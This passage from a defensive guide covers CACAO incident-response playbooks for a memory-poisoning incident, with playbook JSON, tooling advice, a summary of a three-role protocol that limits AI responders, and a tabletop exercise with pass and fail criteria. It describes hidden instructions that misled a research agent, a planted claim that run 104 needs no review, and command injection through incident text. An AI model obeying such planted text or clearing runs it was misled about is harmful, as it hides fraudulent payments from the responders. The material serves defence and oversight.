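      "on_completion": "end--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000009"
    },
    "playbook-action--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000007": {
      "type": "playbook-action",
      "name": "Run the repair playbook",
      "playbook_id": "playbook--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000012",
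      "playbook_version": "2026-11-02T09:00:00.000Z",
      "in_args": ["__repair_list__"],
      "on_success": "end--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000008"
    },
    "end--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000008": {
      "type": "end",
      "name": "End of the approved branch"
    },
    "end--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000009": {
      "type": "end",
      "name": "End of the playbook"
    }
  }
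}
```

Step 5 shows the list to the incident commander and saves the answer in `__decision__`. Step 6 is necessary because step 5 completes successfully even if the commander enters "reject". If `on_success` led straight to the repair, the software would carry it out despite the rejection.

If the answer is "approve", step 7 runs the stated version of the repair playbook. Any other value, including the initial "pending", ends the playbook without a repair, and the external actions stay on hold because only the repair playbook releases them. If nobody answers within four hours, the exception step alerts a second person.

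### What the standard handles poorly

CACAO can repeat a step, but it has no step type that runs once for each item in a list. A `parallel` step can't do this either, because the author has to name its branches in advance, and nobody can know on Tuesday afternoon that there will be 39 exposed runs. An author could loop through the runs with a `while-condition`, but the playbook would still need somewhere to store a list that grows during execution.

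Uncertain answers don't fit well either. An `if-condition` is either true or false, but a trace that finds no new runs may have reached a missing log. The trace service should therefore also return the number of places where the trail ended, and a person should review them before the playbook continues. A `switch-condition` can handle the three verdicts of influenced, not influenced and undecided, as long as its default case leads to "undecided", but it can't be used to determine whether ten reruns were enough to reach a verdict.

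A person has to make that judgement. The playbook can start a replay and show the results, then require a named investigator to enter a verdict and the reason. A fixed rule, such as "influenced if the action recurs in fewer than half of the clean reruns", makes the result look more certain than it is. Under that rule, an action that recurred in 6 of 10 reruns with the tainted entry and 4 of 10 without it would count as influenced, although chance could easily produce the difference.

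An author can work around these limits in three ways.

| Remedy | What it does well | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Hold counts, identifiers and single answers in a form that other CACAO software can read | Awkward for long lists, and parallel branches may overwrite each other's values |
| An extension | Adds fields of the author's own, such as a verdict with its evidence | Another organisation's software may not understand them |
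| A query to an external provenance graph | Holds any number of runs, removes duplicates and keeps the chain that led to each | The search rules are outside the playbook, so its signature doesn't cover them |

The supplier company should run the trace through the external query and use variables for the few values that control the playbook. It needs an extension only if it exchanges verdicts with others. Even then, the extension should define what a verdict must contain, and the verdicts should go in the case file. A playbook is a plan, and OASIS treats every change to its fields as a new version. Writing 39 verdicts into it would create new versions that differ only in the results of one incident.

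The company could also send its trace playbook to the partner firm, which would have to replace the CACAO agents and the trace service with its own. OASIS expects most shared playbooks to need such changes. If the playbook contains the false account number, the company can mark it with a sharing level such as TLP:AMBER to limit who may see it.

### Tools for checking and running playbooks

A JSON schema is a file of rules that lets software check the structure of another file. Cyentific's *cacao json schemas* provided such rules for CACAO, along with Python code to run the check. The company handed them to OASIS in December 2023 and has marked its own copy deprecated, so teams should use the version OASIS maintains.

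A schema check should catch a `decision` step or a missing `agent`. It won't establish that the loop ends at the right moment or that rejecting a repair stops it from being carried out, and it usually can't confirm that every identifier leads to an existing step. The team needs a second check that follows each path from `start` to `end`, and then a run in a test system.

TNO, a Dutch research organisation, built SOARCA, an open-source program that runs CACAO playbooks. CACAO Roaster is an editor that displays a playbook as a diagram. Before choosing a tool, the company should check which features it supports, because some tools may not run every step type. A playbook can declare in a short summary that it uses loops, conditions or other playbooks, so a tool can detect unsupported features before running it. The company should also test how the tool handles a timeout and an error in the middle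 of a loop.

Variables can be dangerous if they contain text from the incident. If a step inserts a supplier's name into a `bash` command and the attacker has put a command inside that name, the tool may run the attacker's command with the response team's permissions. The playbook should pass identifiers such as "entry 412" between steps and leave the text in the evidence store. It should also leave out passwords and refer to a key management system instead, which CACAO allows.

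A language model can draft a playbook from a written procedure, and checking the draft against a schema can show which parts to correct. But a playbook can be valid JSON and still describe a bad investigation. For instance, the model might put the memory reset before the forensic copy, and schema validation wouldn't detect the mistake. A person who knows the procedure has to check the order of the steps, and should sign the playbook only after testing it.

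### AI agents as responders

A company can also have AI agents carry out the steps. These agents can search logs much faster than people, but the attacker's hidden instruction can mislead them as it misled the research agent. The attacker could also plant a claim that run 104 needs no review.

An AI agent could answer the approval step without breaking the CACAO standard, whose definition of a `manual` command covers a person or "a system that acts on behalf of a human". The approval step above therefore names an `individual`, which OASIS defines as a human being. The software still has to enforce this restriction, for example by requiring the incident commander to log in with a device that no agent can use.

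*From Playbooks to Decisions* (Addington, 2026) proposes a protocol that divides a response among three roles. The paper doesn't mention CACAO, but the protocol could work with a CACAO playbook, with the playbook setting the order of the steps and the protocol controlling each action.

1. The Hunter examines the evidence and proposes an action. It includes a link to the evidence and a hash of it, but can't carry out the action.
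2. The Policy role compares the proposal with fixed rules. A language model may suggest how to interpret a rule, but only an ordinary rule-checking program can approve the action.
3. The Responder carries out the action only if it has a signed approval for that proposal, and signs a receipt afterwards.

Each completed cycle produces a Decision Card, a signed record of the evidence, the rule and the result. The cards form a hash chain, so an investigator can detect later changes. If the Responder quarantined entry 412, the investigator could use the card to see which evidence led to the quarantine and which rule allowed it.

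Addington tested the protocol in 50 simulated scenarios with two analysts. With the protocol, the analysts took an average of 4.9 seconds to find the evidence and rule behind an action, compared with 8.6 seconds using unstructured logs. The protocol also did better than structured logs without signatures, but Addington doesn't report by how much, so much of the benefit may come from putting the information in a standard form. The protocol added only 22 milliseconds per decision.

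In another test, 100 hidden instructions targeted the Hunter, and none led to an action outside the rules. With no failures in 100 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Addington gives no figure for how many of these attacks would have succeeded without the protocol. None of them targeted the Policy role, where a compromise could do more damage.

The protocol limits what a misled AI responder can do, but it can't fill in what the responder leaves out. If a hidden instruction leads the Hunter to ignore run 104, the Hunter makes no proposal for the rules to reject. The hash on the evidence doesn't help either, because evidence containing a false statement can still match its hash.

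The supplier company should therefore not let AI responders decide which runs to clear. An ordinary program can follow the identifiers and search for the false account number without interpreting any text. An AI responder can then read individual entries in an isolated environment, with no tools, and suggest additions to the list, but only a person should be able to remove a run. A misled responder could then waste the team's time with false suggestions, but couldn't hide a payment.

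### A tabletop test

In a tabletop exercise, a team talks through an invented incident without touching the live system. The supplier company can use its own incident, changing the names and numbers so that nobody can work from memory. The facilitator gives the team log extracts and keeps an answer key with the 61 starting items, 39 exposed runs and seven external actions. The facilitator also introduces problems that the playbook should handle.

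| What the facilitator introduces | The team passes if | The team fails if |
|---|---|---|
| A memory summary with no listed sources | It adds the summary and starts the trace with 61 items | It starts with 60 |
| Exposed runs that delegated tasks | It continues until a pass finds nothing new, and lists all 39 runs | It stops after the first 24 |
| An error from the trace service on the second pass | The playbook stops and alerts a person | Anyone treats the error as "no new runs" |
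| An exposed run whose input is missing from the log | It records the run as undecided and names the missing record | It clears the run |
| An AI responder's report that run 104 is safe | It keeps the run on the list and checks the payment | It removes the run |
| A correct payment made by an exposed run | It leaves the payment alone | It asks the bank to reverse it |
| An incident commander who rejects the repair or doesn't answer | External actions stay on hold | The repair starts |

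The team should have to meet every criterion, because an average score would let it pass with six good answers and a repair that nobody approved. The company can also set a time limit for the most urgent decision, such as calling the bank within 15 minutes of finding the €4,200 payment.

After the tabletop exercise, the company should run the same playbook in a test copy of its system, with stand-in tools for payments and email, because a discussion won't reveal a wrong timeout or a variable that the software never updates. The facilitator then repeats the trace service error and the missing approval, and checks that the software stops where the team said it would.
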